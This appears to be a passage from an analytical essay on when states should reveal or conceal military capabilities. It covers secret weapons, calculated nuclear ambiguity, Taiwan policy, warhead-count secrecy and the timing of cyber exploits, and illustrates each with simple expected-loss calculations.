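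This is encouraging, but much of the evidence about the deception comes from a participant who relied on unclassified sources. Soviet engineers might also have been working on a countermeasure that the CIA had not noticed. Green and Long claim only that the disclosures may have strengthened deterrence. Mahnken is more confident. In *Selective Disclosure*, a War on the Rocks article with the same title as his study, he counts the unveiling of two stealth aircraft, the F-117 and the B-2, among the successes of US policy towards the Soviet Union.

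The US Air Force tried a simpler kind of partial disclosure in 2014, when it announced that it had satellites able to watch other satellites in high orbits. It did so partly to deter other countries from interfering with American satellites. A country that believed the announcement would expect the Americans to find out who was responsible for any interference.

An adversary may also doubt information it has stolen. In the International Security interview, E. J. Herold, a former NATO official, mentions stolen data on the American F-35 fighter, which he thinks China used for its similar-looking J-20. Long replies that thieves who take large amounts of data cannot be sure all of it is genuine. However, a state that regularly plants false data may have trouble getting its rivals to believe something true.

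### What does secrecy cost its owner?

Holmes argues that concealment can reduce a weapon's value even in war. If crews never practise with a weapon under realistic conditions, they will probably use it badly, and the weapon might not work at all. Mahnken gives the example of the mitrailleuse, an early machine gun that the French developed in the 1860s. They kept it so secret that the army had little opportunity to learn how to use it, and it made almost no difference in the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71.

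In the formula, A is then smaller for a secret weapon than for a known one. If lack of practice reduces the benefit from 40 to 30, the loss under secrecy is 0.10 × 70 = 7.0, the same as when the weapon is revealed and the adversary counters it completely.

Secrecy also makes planning harder. The US government restricts its most sensitive projects, called special access programs, to a small number of approved people. Green and Long write that many players lack access to these programs even in classified war games. One American wargamer complained that secret capabilities appear in the games as "magic pixie dust", which players have to trust without knowing what it does. The few people who can see all the programs are very senior and busy. Green and Long recommend a single oversight committee with full-time staff who have broad access, because someone has to compare the secrets before deciding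 which ones to reveal.

Secrecy is expensive in money too, and Mahnken thinks it is becoming harder to maintain because of commercial satellites and amateurs with phone cameras.

### Provoking a countermeasure on purpose

Green and Long treat the adversary's countermeasure as the drawback of revealing a weapon. Mahnken thinks a state may sometimes want to provoke a countermeasure, because the adversary will then have less money for something more dangerous. The United States could try to get a rival to spend billions on defences by demonstrating technology that it never intends to deploy, or by showing a weapon that is becoming obsolete anyway.

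Mahnken proposes five questions for a government that is deciding what to reveal:

- How important does the rival think the capability is?
- How will the rival's bureaucracy react?
- How quickly can the rival counter it?
- How much effort will that take?
- How soon can the state that revealed the capability take the next step?

Mahnken's middle three questions concern responsiveness, and the last resembles uniqueness, since a country with a successor nearly ready has less to lose. Green and Long's two variables don't cover his first question, which matters a great deal in the formula because a capability that the rival thinks unimportant will not reduce the chance of war.

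He also suggests hinting at weapons that do not exist. Rivals may take the hint seriously if the state has surprised them before, because they would expect it to have more in reserve. But rivals who know about such tricks may also discount honest disclosures. Mahnken mentions the nuclear delivery systems that President Putin unveiled with digital animation in March 2018, and urges the US government to be sceptical of Chinese and Russian weapons that look too good to be true, so that it doesn't waste money on countering them.

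### When other states copy the weapon

Revealing a weapon may also help others build it. Allison and Herzog (2020) raised this risk of technological diffusion in *Correspondence*, an exchange with Green and Long. A copied weapon can harm its inventor even if the original still works, and the copier may be a third country that was not the intended audience. Neither the weapon's uniqueness nor the adversary's responsiveness measures this danger directly.

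If diffusion adds an expected loss of D, revealing the weapon in the first example has an expected loss of 5.6 + D, and secrecy is better whenever D is more than 0.4. A modest risk of diffusion could therefore reverse a close decision.

D depends on how much rivals learn from the display. Learning that something is possible can be enough to persuade other governments to fund research, and Mahnken lists fear of imitation among the reasons armed forces hide breakthroughs. Partial disclosure reduces the risk of imitation but doesn't eliminate it. The risk is also smaller if rivals are about to make the same discovery themselves.

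### Revealing a weapon in a crisis

Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu (2024), in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), are more optimistic than Green and Long about crises. In their formal model, an aggressor and a defender bargain without full knowledge of each other's strength. They identify three situations in which it is rational to reveal a secret weapon.

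- **Reveal to substitute.** A much stronger state shows a new weapon instead of sending ships or troops, because its rival has underestimated it. This works only if the rival notices the display and revises its estimate.
- **Reveal to reduce risk.** The two sides are about equally strong, but one is gambling because it fears a loss. The other reveals a weapon to make it reconsider.
- **Reveal to compensate.** A state whose weapons have performed badly in another war shows new ones to restore its reputation. The report expects Russia to do this after its setbacks in Ukraine.

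The report describes the model in words rather than equations, which makes it hard to tell how much the results depend on particular assumptions. Some of the examples also fit poorly. The report defines the first situation as one where a state wants to change the status quo, but illustrates it with the United States defending Taiwan. In the second situation, it suggests that a Chinese gamble over Taiwan might have more to do with palace intrigue and economic decline than with military judgement. If so, better information about the military balance might not change the decision. Also, a state whose weapons have just performed poorly has a strong motive to exaggerate its new ones, so its rivals have good reason to doubt its claims.

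Revealing the weapon in a crisis has the advantage that if war may start next week, the adversary has no time to develop a countermeasure. Suppose that the chance of war is 50 per cent if the state keeps its weapon secret and 35 per cent if it reveals it, and that L and A are 100 and 40 as before. The expected loss is then 0.5 × (100 − 40) = 30 if the state keeps the weapon secret and 0.35 × (100 − 40) = 21 if it reveals it.

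The countermeasure matters if the dispute returns. Suppose that whenever the first crisis ends peacefully, there is a second one with a 50 per cent chance of war, and that the adversary has by then fully countered a revealed weapon. The total expected losses are

secrecy in both crises: 30 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 60 = 45

revealing in the first: 21 + 0.65 × 0.5 × 100 = 53.5.

Long's example of the territorial dispute suggests that revealing is now the worse choice. Jensen and his co-authors think a display can buy time to negotiate. That would be worthwhile if the negotiators could settle the dispute permanently. Mahnken doubts that unveiling a weapon during a crisis will often outweigh the political motives behind the crisis. Jensen and his co-authors also mention an older view, which they attribute to the political scientist Robert Axelrod, that a state should save new technology for the greatest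 possible effect in war.

### Parades and hints

Recent disclosures have mostly involved weapons that do not depend on secrecy. China long concealed its new weapons to avoid alarming other countries, but in 2015 it began to display some of its most advanced missiles in parades. On 3 September 2025 it paraded land-, sea- and air-launched nuclear missiles together for the first time, and it gave up little by showing them.

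The United States has been less forthcoming about its plans to defend Taiwan. The Atlantic Council quotes Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the region, as saying in 2024 that he would use "a number of classified capabilities" to make invaders' lives "utterly miserable for a month". This told Chinese engineers almost nothing they could use to counter these capabilities, but Chinese planners also had little reason to believe him beyond what they already knew about American technology.

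## Why do nuclear states leave their thresholds vague?

Admiral Paparo announced that he had secret weapons without saying what they were. By contrast, everyone knows roughly what nuclear weapons the United States has, but its government declines to say when it would use them. Officials call this calculated ambiguity. The ambiguity is about a future decision, whereas Saddam Hussein encouraged doubt about whether he had any weapons at all. An enemy who knew the threshold for a nuclear response could attack just below it, even though it could not build a countermeasure to the decision.

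### From the warning to Iraq to the policy of 2026

James Baker, US Secretary of State under President George H. W. Bush, coined the term to describe how the administration had warned Iraq before the Gulf War. On 9 January 1991, Bush wrote to Saddam that the United States would not tolerate chemical or biological attacks, the destruction of Kuwait's oil fields, or terrorism against the coalition, and that the American people would "demand the strongest possible response". The letter did not mention nuclear weapons. Baker told the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, that Americans would want vengeance for a chemical or biological attack and had the means to exact it. He was much clearer that the United States would then remove the Iraqi regime.

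Baker later wrote that he had deliberately left the impression that nuclear retaliation was possible, though Bush had ruled it out at a meeting at Camp David on 24 December. Sagan (2000), in *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats*, assembled this history from the participants' memoirs. He quotes Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, who saw "no point in undermining the deterrence" that this ambiguity "might be offering".

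The Clinton administration made the practice general policy. The United States had given up biological weapons and was destroying its chemical ones, so it could not answer a biological or chemical attack in kind. It had also promised in 1995 not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty unless they attacked alongside a nuclear power. In 1996 it signed the protocols to a treaty making Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone, but said they would not limit its options if a member of the zone used weapons of mass destruction. Officials justified this with the legal doctrine of belligerent reprisal, under which one side's breach of an agreement can excuse a proportionate breach by the other.

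Later administrations set out the policy in Nuclear Posture Reviews, the Pentagon's periodic statements of nuclear strategy. The Obama and Trump reviews both said that the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances" to defend its vital interests or those of its allies and partners. The Trump review added that these could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", for example on civilians, infrastructure or nuclear command systems. The Biden administration's 2022 review rejected a promise never to use nuclear weapons first, because rivals were developing non-nuclear weapons "that could inflict strategic-level damage".

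On 5 August 2026, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, described a review that will recommend more options for limited nuclear use, but confirmed that the official policy on when the United States would use nuclear weapons would stay the same. The new options probably mean more types of short-range, low-yield weapons, according to Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026).

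France is also vague about its threshold. It says it would use nuclear weapons to defend its vital interests, and Fayet (2026), in *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l'épreuve d'un nouvel ordre européen*, notes that a 1972 white paper already recognised that events abroad could affect them. But France says more than the United States about what it would do first. Barone (2026), in *More warheads, less transparency*, reports that President Emmanuel Macron has confirmed the option of a single nuclear strike that would serve as a final warning and never be repeated.

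### The case for vagueness

Suppose that an attack can be of any size from 0 to 100, that its size is also its value to the attacker, and that the attacker would lose 1,000 if the United States retaliated with nuclear weapons. If the United States announces that it will retaliate against anything larger than 50, the attacker chooses 50. If instead the attacker thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, an attack of size 10 has a 10 per cent chance of crossing it. The attacker would gain 10 and expect to lose 100, so it does not attack, and the same is true at every other size. This works only if the attacker thinks that even a small attack might cross the threshold. If it is sure that nobody would use nuclear weapons over an attack of size 30 or smaller, it will attack at 30.

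The defence analyst Matthew Costlow (2021) writes in *Believe It or Not* that a red line should be clear enough to deter without inviting aggression just short of it. An attacker then has to gamble both that the United States will not use nuclear weapons and that the attack will succeed against American conventional forces.

He also thinks the range of dangerous non-nuclear attacks is growing. Russian conventional cruise missiles could destroy American nuclear submarines in port, and Russia and China are developing weapons that could disable the satellites American nuclear command depends on. A government that had ruled out nuclear retaliation for such attacks could not threaten it even when one was imminent.

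America's allies want it to keep the option of using nuclear weapons first. The Obama administration reportedly considered a more restrictive policy twice, and Japan, South Korea, Britain, France and Germany objected strongly. Several of these allies are closer than the United States to countries that might attack them with chemical or biological weapons.

### The commitment trap

Sagan agrees that nuclear threats can deter chemical and biological attacks, and that is why he worries about them. His argument goes as follows.

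1. Uncertainty about the response does not deter by itself. The attacker's estimate of the probability of retaliation has to be high enough.
2. That estimate depends on how much the United States has at stake, what the enemy could do in return, whether the president has a reputation for toughness, how legitimate a nuclear strike would seem, and what the president would lose by failing to carry out a threat.
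3. The attacker can judge all of these except the last before anyone makes a threat. A president's words should not change its view of American interests or of the president's character, because an irresolute president would say the same things.
4. A threat therefore deters only by making it more costly for the president to back down, which makes nuclear retaliation more likely.
5. If the attack comes anyway, the president is under pressure to use nuclear weapons in a situation where he would otherwise have chosen not to.

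Even a believable threat can fail to deter. It may come after the enemy has decided to attack. The enemy may keep the attack small, hope to remain anonymous, or try to frame a rival. An officer may also use the weapons without authority or after a false alarm.

Suppose that without a nuclear threat there is a 10 per cent chance of a biological attack, and a 10 per cent chance that the president would answer one with nuclear weapons. The chance of American nuclear use is then 0.10 × 0.10, or 1 per cent. Now suppose that a threat halves the chance of an attack and triples the chance of a nuclear reply:

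0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015, or 1.5 per cent.

The threat halves the chance of an attack, from 10% to 5%, but raises the chance of nuclear use by half, from 1% to 1.5%. If B is the harm from an attack and N the additional harm from a nuclear reply, the expected harm is 0.10B + 0.01N without the threat and 0.05B + 0.015N with it. The threat is therefore worth making only if N is less than ten times B. A chemical attack on troops might kill a few hundred people, and the first use of nuclear weapons in war since 1945 would probably do more than ten times that harm. The threat could be worthwhile against a biological attack that started an epidemic and killed a large part of a city.

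Part of N would be the effect on other countries. In February 1991 the former Indian prime minister Rajiv Gandhi first publicly supported testing and deploying Indian nuclear weapons, on the condition that the United States used its own in the Gulf. Sagan expects that many governments able to build a bomb would reconsider their restraint after an American strike. By contrast, the defence analyst David Gompert thought in 1998 that nuclear retaliation for a biological attack would make any later use of weapons of mass destruction less likely, at least against the United States. Sagan replies that this assumes no new wave of proliferation. No country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, so there is no evidence that could settle the disagreement.

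For the same reason, Sagan has to illustrate the trap with a crisis in which nobody used nuclear weapons. In September 1962 President John F. Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. His warning came too late, because the Soviet leaders had already decided to send them. When American aircraft found the missiles in October, Kennedy told his advisers, "Last month I should have said that we don't care." He believed his vague statements had committed him to act. But he chose a naval blockade over an air strike, even though an aide had already drafted the speech for the strike. The case shows that a vague warning can commit a president to do something, but not that it can commit him to the most extreme action available.

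### Keeping a threat vague

Bush stuck to his vague wording during the Gulf War, but some of his subordinates did not. General Norman Schwarzkopf, the coalition commander, said publicly that the "rules of this campaign will probably change" if Saddam used weapons of mass destruction. A Marine general promised "something worse, something terrible" and later admitted he had made it up.

Clinton's officials also had difficulty keeping the threshold vague. In 1996 a Pentagon official said that a nuclear bomb would be the "weapon of choice" against a suspected Libyan chemical weapons plant, and the reaction was so hostile that the Pentagon had to deny any such plan. Two years later General Eugene Habiger, then head of Strategic Command, told reporters that nuclear weapons "will be used" against rogue states that used weapons of mass destruction. The press reported this and ignored his correction.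 Sagan concludes that "ambiguity is not a natural resting place for military planners". Such remarks matter because a president may feel bound by what other governments think his government has promised, whichever official made the remark.

Bush's example may also make ambiguity harder for his successors. He avoided the trap because he had decided in advance not to use nuclear weapons, so his hints did not change the chance of a nuclear reply. In the example above, a pure bluff that halved the chance of an attack would also halve the risk of nuclear use. But he, Scowcroft and Baker revealed the bluff in their memoirs, and Sagan fears that a future president who wants to be believed will have to be more explicit.

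New weapons could also change the attacker's estimate, because they affect more than the president's reputation. Colby argues that a president whose only options are large strategic strikes may well refuse to order one. A smaller strike would have less severe consequences and seem more legitimate, so a president would have more reason to order it and an enemy more reason to expect it. Correll says the new weapons are meant to make an adversary less willing to use similar ones. But the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) raises the question of whether US regional defence plans will come to rely on threats to start a nuclear war.

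### Did the threat work in 1991?

Iraq did not use chemical or biological weapons against the coalition, and many American officials credited nuclear threats. Iraqi accounts support this view. General Wafic al-Samarrai, the head of Iraqi military intelligence, said that he and others had told Saddam the Americans would respond with nuclear weapons. In 1995, when United Nations inspectors forced Iraq to admit that it had fitted biological warheads to missiles, senior Iraqis said that Bush's letter had stopped them from using the warheads.

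Sagan gives several reasons for doubting these accounts. By 1995 Saddam wanted foreign sympathy, which he could hope to gain by portraying Iraq as the victim of nuclear threats. Telling his commanders that he had spared his people a nuclear attack would also have sounded better than saying he had feared for his own position. And Iraq did two of the three things Bush had forbidden in his letter, since it set fire to the Kuwaiti oil fields and Saddam ordered terrorist attacks on American targets.

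The threat may have worked despite the oil fires, since Saddam may have thought that only a chemical attack was serious enough to bring a nuclear reply. But the fires show that the letter by itself was not enough to prevent them. The United States had also threatened to overthrow him if he used chemical weapons, and that threat alone could explain why he didn't.

Nuclear threats may even have made an accidental chemical or biological attack more likely. In April 1990 Saddam told visiting American senators that his base commanders had orders to fire chemical weapons at Israel if an atomic bomb struck an Iraqi city and they received no instructions. He announced this arrangement, whereas the Soviet Union had kept Perimeter secret. Iraqi authorities later said that a special missile unit had 25 biological and 50 chemical warheads, which it could use on its own authority if nuclear weapons destroyed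 Baghdad.

An Iraqi officer with orders to retaliate might have mistaken a conventional explosion for a nuclear one. On 28 January 1991 American bombs set off an ammunition bunker near Basra, and the blast was so large that the Soviet Union and Israel asked Washington whether it had been nuclear. Ten days later a British commando who saw a huge conventional bomb explode reported over an open radio that "the blokes have just nuked Kuwait".

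### Is there a safer threat?

Costlow disputes that the trap exists. He argues that a president whose words are intentionally vague has promised nothing, and so has little reason to use nuclear weapons just to keep his word. Sagan replies that if a threat creates no commitment, it adds no deterrence.

Costlow can escape this dilemma by making a weaker claim, that ambiguity may simply avoid reducing a fear the enemy already has. An enemy has reason to fear American nuclear weapons because they exist and because American interests may be at stake. But then declared policy matters less than either man suggests, and a promise not to retaliate with nuclear weapons would weaken deterrence only if the enemy believed it. Sagan partly accepts this, since he thinks an enemy planning a biological attack that would kill thousands would fear nuclear retaliation whatever American officials had said.

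In 2000 Sagan argued that the United States should replace calculated ambiguity with a promise that its conventional retaliation for any chemical or biological attack would be "certain, swift, and devastating". He thought officials would find a clear policy easier to keep to than a vague one, but admitted that the country would lose the extra deterrence that comes from a nuclear commitment.

In *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), Sagan again called for an end to calculated ambiguity, so that the United States would threaten nuclear use only in response to nuclear attack. Against biological weapons and cyberattacks, he would rely in the long run on denial, protecting people and infrastructure so well that such attacks would be useless. He would also use conventional weapons to destroy the attackers or their capabilities. This matters because denial alone rarely makes failure certain,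 and the threat of retaliation makes failure worse for an attacker that the United States can identify.

He also describes a secret war game in which the Obama administration practised its response to a Russian nuclear strike on a NATO base in the Baltics. One group of senior officials ordered a conventional attack on Russian forces. Another chose to use nuclear weapons against Belarus, which had taken no part in the strike. Their disagreement suggests that some of the ambiguity in American policy is probably real uncertainty, which changing the official wording would not remove.

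### No first use

China has pledged since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. The Soviet Union made the same pledge in 1982, and Russia dropped it in 1993. American supporters of such a pledge think it would help arms control and make rivals less afraid of a surprise attack, and so less likely to strike first.

Costlow compared these expectations with four cases: the Chinese and Soviet pledges, India's (which he dates from 2003), and a 1928 Soviet promise not to use chemical weapons first. He found almost none of the expected benefits, and attributes their absence to other states not believing the promises. China's and India's pledges should be the easiest to believe, because both countries have had fairly small arsenals at low readiness and may store some warheads apart from their missiles, but each country doubts the other's pledge.

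Four cases are a small sample, and the finding also weakens part of Costlow's argument. If rivals don't believe such pledges, an American one would not encourage them to attack. The harm would have to come from allies who did believe it and felt abandoned. Costlow makes both points, and they are compatible, but together they suggest that a pledge would affect America's alliances more than its enemies' calculations.

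Some policies fall between a vague threshold and a no-first-use pledge. Under a "sole purpose" policy, nuclear weapons would exist only to deter nuclear attacks, though some analysts treat this as equivalent to no first use. Other policies would allow first use against a threat to the existence of the United States or an ally. Costlow objects that allies would disagree about what counts as such a threat. A small country on Russia's border might regard even a limited invasion as one.

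### Taiwan and the two audiences

American policy on Taiwan is vague about whether the United States would fight at all. Chang-Liao and Fang (2022), who defend the policy, define this "strategic ambiguity" as a condition in which neither China nor Taiwan knows whether the United States would intervene in a war between them. Payne (2021) explains in *The Taiwan Question* that this vagueness is supposed to discourage China from attacking and Taiwan from provoking China by declaring independence.

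It is not obvious how one policy could both deter China and get Taiwan to pay for its own defence. Suppose China would gain 40 from an attack if the Americans stayed out and lose 60 if they came. It attacks if it thinks the chance of intervention is below 40 per cent. Suppose also that Taiwan will pay for a strong defence only if it thinks that chance is below 30 per cent. If both sides know the probability, no value achieves both aims. At 35 per cent, for example, China attacks and Taiwan neglects its defences.

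*Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment* uses a formal model to propose a solution to this problem. In the model, American neutrality invites Chinese aggression, while a promise of protection creates moral hazard, meaning that Taiwan takes less care because someone else will bear the consequences. The policy that deters best is ambiguous in a sense associated with Daniel Ellsberg, who showed that people treat unknown odds differently from known ones. Nobody can attach a single probability to American intervention, so China behaves as if the United States would defend Taiwan, and Taiwan behaves as if it would not.

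In the example, suppose both governments know only that the chance of intervention is between 20 and 60 per cent. If each plans for its worst case, China plans for 60 and does not attack, while Taiwan plans for 20 and pays for its defences. This result depends on both being pessimistic. If both were optimistic, China would plan for 20 and attack, and Taiwan would plan for 60 and be unprepared.

In the model, ambiguity works only while the United States is sufficiently stronger than China. Once China is about as powerful and can offer guarantees of its own, the United States does better to commit itself and accept weaker deterrence, because Taiwan might otherwise change sides.

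Taiwan has not behaved quite as the model predicts. War on the Rocks' *The Counter Intuitive Sensibility of Taiwan's New Defense Strategy* (2021) argues that Taiwan, unsure of American help, designed its strategy to make that help as likely as possible, even though this meant its forces would not hold out as long against a Chinese attack. American ambiguity had made Taiwan anxious but had not led it to prepare to fight alone. The article recommends a clear American commitment, which would reassure Taiwan and let Washington persuade it to adopt a more durable defence.

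Others want clarity because of China. Washington Examiner's *Games Countries Play* points out that the worst policy is to announce a weak commitment and then fight anyway, since this invites an attack and leads to war. The famous example is Britain in July 1914, when Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, would neither promise Germany neutrality nor guarantee the security of France and Russia. Benson's *Constructing International Security* notes that people have blamed such vague commitments for many wars.

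Before making a defence commitment to Taiwan, the United States would have to decide whether it covered a blockade or harassment short of war, what response it was promising, and how to make Taiwan reform its defences in return, according to the Belfer Center's *Debating U.S. Commitments to Taiwan*. Recent American policy seems to have moved away from a clear commitment. An editorial in the Taipei Times (2025) complained that a new American strategy document had diluted the political commitment to Taiwan and left the island's status more ambiguous.

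### Hiding the number of warheads

Some nuclear states have also become more secretive about the size of their arsenals. In March 2021 the British government raised the ceiling on its stockpile to 260 warheads and stopped publishing figures for its operational stockpile and for the warheads and missiles it deploys. On 2 March 2026, when France had fewer than 300 warheads, Macron announced that he had ordered an increase and that France would no longer publish figures. Daily Sabah's *France to boost nuclear arsenal for first time in decades* (2026) reports that he did not say how large the increase would be. CSIS's *Macron's Île-Longue Speech* calls the increase the first since 1992.

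Macron said he wanted "to put an end to any speculation", according to European Pravda's *Macron* (2026), but withholding the size of an arsenal usually encourages it. A better reason for secrecy is that an enemy finds it harder to plan a disarming attack on an arsenal it cannot count. This probably matters little for France, which keeps part of its arsenal on submarines at sea. If an enemy could stop 80 per cent of French warheads, France could still deliver 58 out of 290, or 80 out of 400. Either strike would do more damage than almost any war aim could be worth. Secrecy also lets a government change the size of its arsenal without defending each change in public.

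The French newspaper L'Humanité (2026) called Macron's decision a real break with transparency. One argument for publishing figures is that rivals who lack them may plan for the largest plausible arsenal and build more weapons themselves. Another is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges its members to work in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, and it is hard for a government to show good faith about numbers it keeps secret. Sagan argues that more non-nuclear states cooperate with the United States on preventing proliferation when they think it is meeting this obligation.

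Outsiders will keep estimating the size of nuclear stockpiles. A February 2026 study by the Federation of American Scientists put the American military stockpile at about 3,700 warheads, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax. A government's own figure isn't independently verified either, since no foreign inspector counts French warheads, for example. But if a government publishes a figure every year, a rival's spies can compare those figures with what they find, so lying carries some risk.

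## Do cyber weapons lose their value once they are disclosed?

A software company that learns of a flaw in its product can usually fix it with an update, and a cyber weapon that relied on the flaw then stops working wherever people install the update. Libicki (2009), in *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar*, observed that attacks in cyberspace "deplete themselves quickly". By contrast, learning how many warheads France has would not let a rival eliminate any of them.

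### Flaw, exploit and access

A cyberattack usually needs a flaw, an exploit, and access. A flaw is a mistake in the target's software that lets an outsider make it do something its designers did not intend. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Access is a way of reaching the computer, such as an internet connection or a person inside the building. A flaw is called a zero-day when the people who could fix it don't know about it, and so have had zero days to fix it.

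Disclosure can remove each of the three. A manufacturer that understands the flaw can publish a patch. A security company with a copy of the exploit can program its products to recognise it, even on computers that still have the flaw. An owner who discovers how an intruder got in can change the passwords or disconnect the machine. In Green and Long's terms, the target of a cyber weapon can often respond quickly and cheaply.

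Some cyber weapons last much longer than others. A flaw in a system's basic design may remain until someone replaces the system. Flaws in popular web browsers tend to be found sooner than flaws in the software that runs a power station, because many people search browsers for flaws and few outsiders ever see the power station's software. An attacker who logs in with a stolen password loses nothing when the manufacturer patches its software. The payload, the part of the weapon that does the damage, also matters, because a victim notices a factory shutting down sooner than it notices someone copying files. A weapon's lifetime also depends on the skill of both sides. Short lifetimes favour great powers, which have the resources to keep replacing the weapons they lose.

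### What a display can show

In *Brandishing cyberattack capabilities*, a study for the US Office of the Secretary of Defense, Libicki (2013) asked whether the United States could deter other countries by displaying its cyber weapons. According to Harris (2013), a display would declare that the United States has a capability, suggest that it might use that capability in a particular circumstance, and indicate that doing so would really hurt. A government cannot show an exploit in a military parade, so the most obvious method is to break into the rival's system and leave a "calling card", in the hope that the technicians who find it will tell their national leaders.

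Breaking into a system does not prove that the intruder can make it fail. The intruder must also know what would make it fail and be able to stop its administrators from quickly repairing the damage. *Brandishing Cyberattack Capabilities*, Al Jundi's summary of the study, adds that a break-in may frighten the target anyway if its leaders cannot tell the difference between breaking in and being able to cause a failure. Repeated break-ins are more persuasive than one because they suggest that the intruder can return at any time.

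A display can also serve to make a rival distrust its own networks. A country considering an expensive networked army might decide against it if it keeps finding intruders in its military systems. The intruder does not have to identify itself for this to work. Hinting that someone has altered the rival's data might even be enough.

Displays can backfire or fail. Healey (2023), in *The Lingering Power of Cyber Brandishing*, quotes Libicki's warning that a specific display will probably persuade the target "to redouble its efforts to find or route around the exploited flaw". The target may also misread the display, for example by mistaking a warning for the start of an attack. Or it may not care, because it expects to disconnect its systems in wartime or thinks it has no alternative to fighting. Libicki concluded that brandishing is "no panacea" and is unlikely to help a government that others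 think is unwilling to fight or unable to identify its attackers.

Five years later, Libicki (2018) was more doubtful. He argues in *Expectations of Cyber Deterrence* that neither side can predict what a cyberattack will do, partly because nobody knows how long the victim will take to recover. A leader tempted to start a war is probably an optimist, so he can tell himself that a cyberattack will fail, but he would find it harder to dismiss an air raid. He may also conclude that the United States would not use a weapon whose effects it cannot predict.

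Libicki also points out that the threat cannot be worth much more than the cost of defending against it. Suppose that a country would gain 20 from attacking its neighbour, and that an effective American cyber reprisal would do it 100 worth of damage without undoing the gain. The country should hold back if it thinks such a reprisal is more than 20 per cent likely. But if it can protect its networks for 10, it can do that, attack, and still come out 10 ahead.

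Emphasising a cyber threat may weaken deterrence, because a rival may infer that the United States is no longer considering harsher responses. Libicki therefore thinks the United States should probably brandish cyberattacks only to deter aggression that comes through cyberspace.

### When should a state use an exploit?

A state that hides an exploit may lose it anyway, because someone else may find the flaw. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, treat this as a problem of timing. Their model uses the following quantities:

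- **Stakes (s)** are what the owner would gain by using the exploit now. The owner knows the present stakes and how likely various future stakes are, but not when they will arise.
- **Stealth (S)** is the probability that the exploit will still work next year if the owner uses it now.
- **Persistence (P)** is the probability that it will still work next year if the owner does not use it.
- **The discount rate (w)** is the value today of gaining 1 a year from now.

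The owner chooses a threshold T and uses the exploit whenever the stakes are at least that high. Let p be the probability that this happens in a given year, and G the average gain when it does. The value of the exploit, V, is then

V = p × (G + w × S × V) + (1 − p) × w × P × V,

which gives

V = p × G / (1 − w × P + p × w × (P − S)).

Suppose the stakes each year are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, and that w is 0.9, P is 0.8 and S is 0.4. With a threshold of 3, the owner uses the exploit whenever the stakes are at least 3. This happens in four years out of six on average, with an average gain of 4.5 per use. The exploit is then worth 3/0.52, or about 5.77. Other thresholds give lower values.

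| Threshold | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the exploit | 5.47 | 5.75 | 5.77 | 5.43 | 4.58 | 2.94 |

It follows that the owner should use the exploit now if

s > w × (P − S) × V.

The right-hand side is what the owner expects to lose in the future by using the exploit today. In the example it is 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77 = 2.08, so the owner attacks when the stakes are 3 and waits when they are 2.

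If P is only 0.2 and S is 0.1, the owner should use the exploit immediately, however low the stakes, because it will probably stop working soon even if unused. Greater stealth also lowers the threshold, because the owner can expect to use the exploit again. Rare but very large stakes raise it. For example, if the possible stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and P and S are again 0.8 and 0.4, the best threshold is 8. Axelrod and Iliev warn that a country should not judge its vulnerability by the attacks it sees in quiet times, because its enemies may be saving their best exploits.

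Axelrod and Iliev apply their model to Stuxnet, the malicious software that disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. Stuxnet depended on four zero-days, so it would have stopped working as soon as someone fixed any essential one. Its designers hid it well enough that it went undetected for 17 months. Low persistence, high stealth and high stakes all favour using a weapon early, and the attackers apparently did. The case fits the model well, but Axelrod and Iliev estimated the stakes after the event. They also explain Iran's hasty attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco by presuming that Iran thought the stakes were high. Almost any attack would fit the model if the stakes could be inferred this way.

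Axelrod and Iliev's example of bad timing comes from trade. In September 2010, while Japan was holding the captain of a Chinese fishing boat, China stopped exporting rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics and cars. China controlled 97 per cent of world exports, and Japan released the captain within three days. Other countries then invested in their own production. They conclude that China should have saved this power for a more important dispute. But when China restricted rare-earth exports again in 2025, foreign carmakers soon ran short. Importers had known about their vulnerability for 15 years but had not removed it, because that would have been slow and expensive.

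Axelrod and Iliev do not consider showing an exploit without using it, but their formula gives an estimate of what the owner would lose by doing so. If the target then removed the flaw completely, the owner in the first example would lose w × P × V = 0.9 × 0.8 × 5.77 = 4.15, which is more than it would gain from an attack with stakes of 4. If the exploit still had a 40 per cent chance of working a year after the display, the loss would be 2.08.

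### How long do secret flaws last?

In 2017, RAND researchers Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private research group. The exploits and the flaws they used lasted 6.9 years on average before someone disclosed them publicly. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine years. Outsiders found about 5.7 per cent of the stock each year, a figure that *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) still cites.

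Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris reported a much higher rate in the same year. They examined more than 4,300 flaws, mostly in browsers and phone software, and found that someone else independently discovered 15 to 20 per cent of them within a year. Axelrod and Iliev had cited a rate of 3 to 5 per cent over three years for browsers.

These studies counted different things. Herr and his colleagues counted duplicates among flaws reported to manufacturers. Manufacturers often pay for such reports, so many people were searching the same code at the same time. The RAND researchers compared a private collection of flaws with public disclosures. The owners of such a collection have reason to look for flaws that others will miss, and if a foreign intelligence service had found the same flaw and kept it secret, the researchers would not have counted the duplicate.

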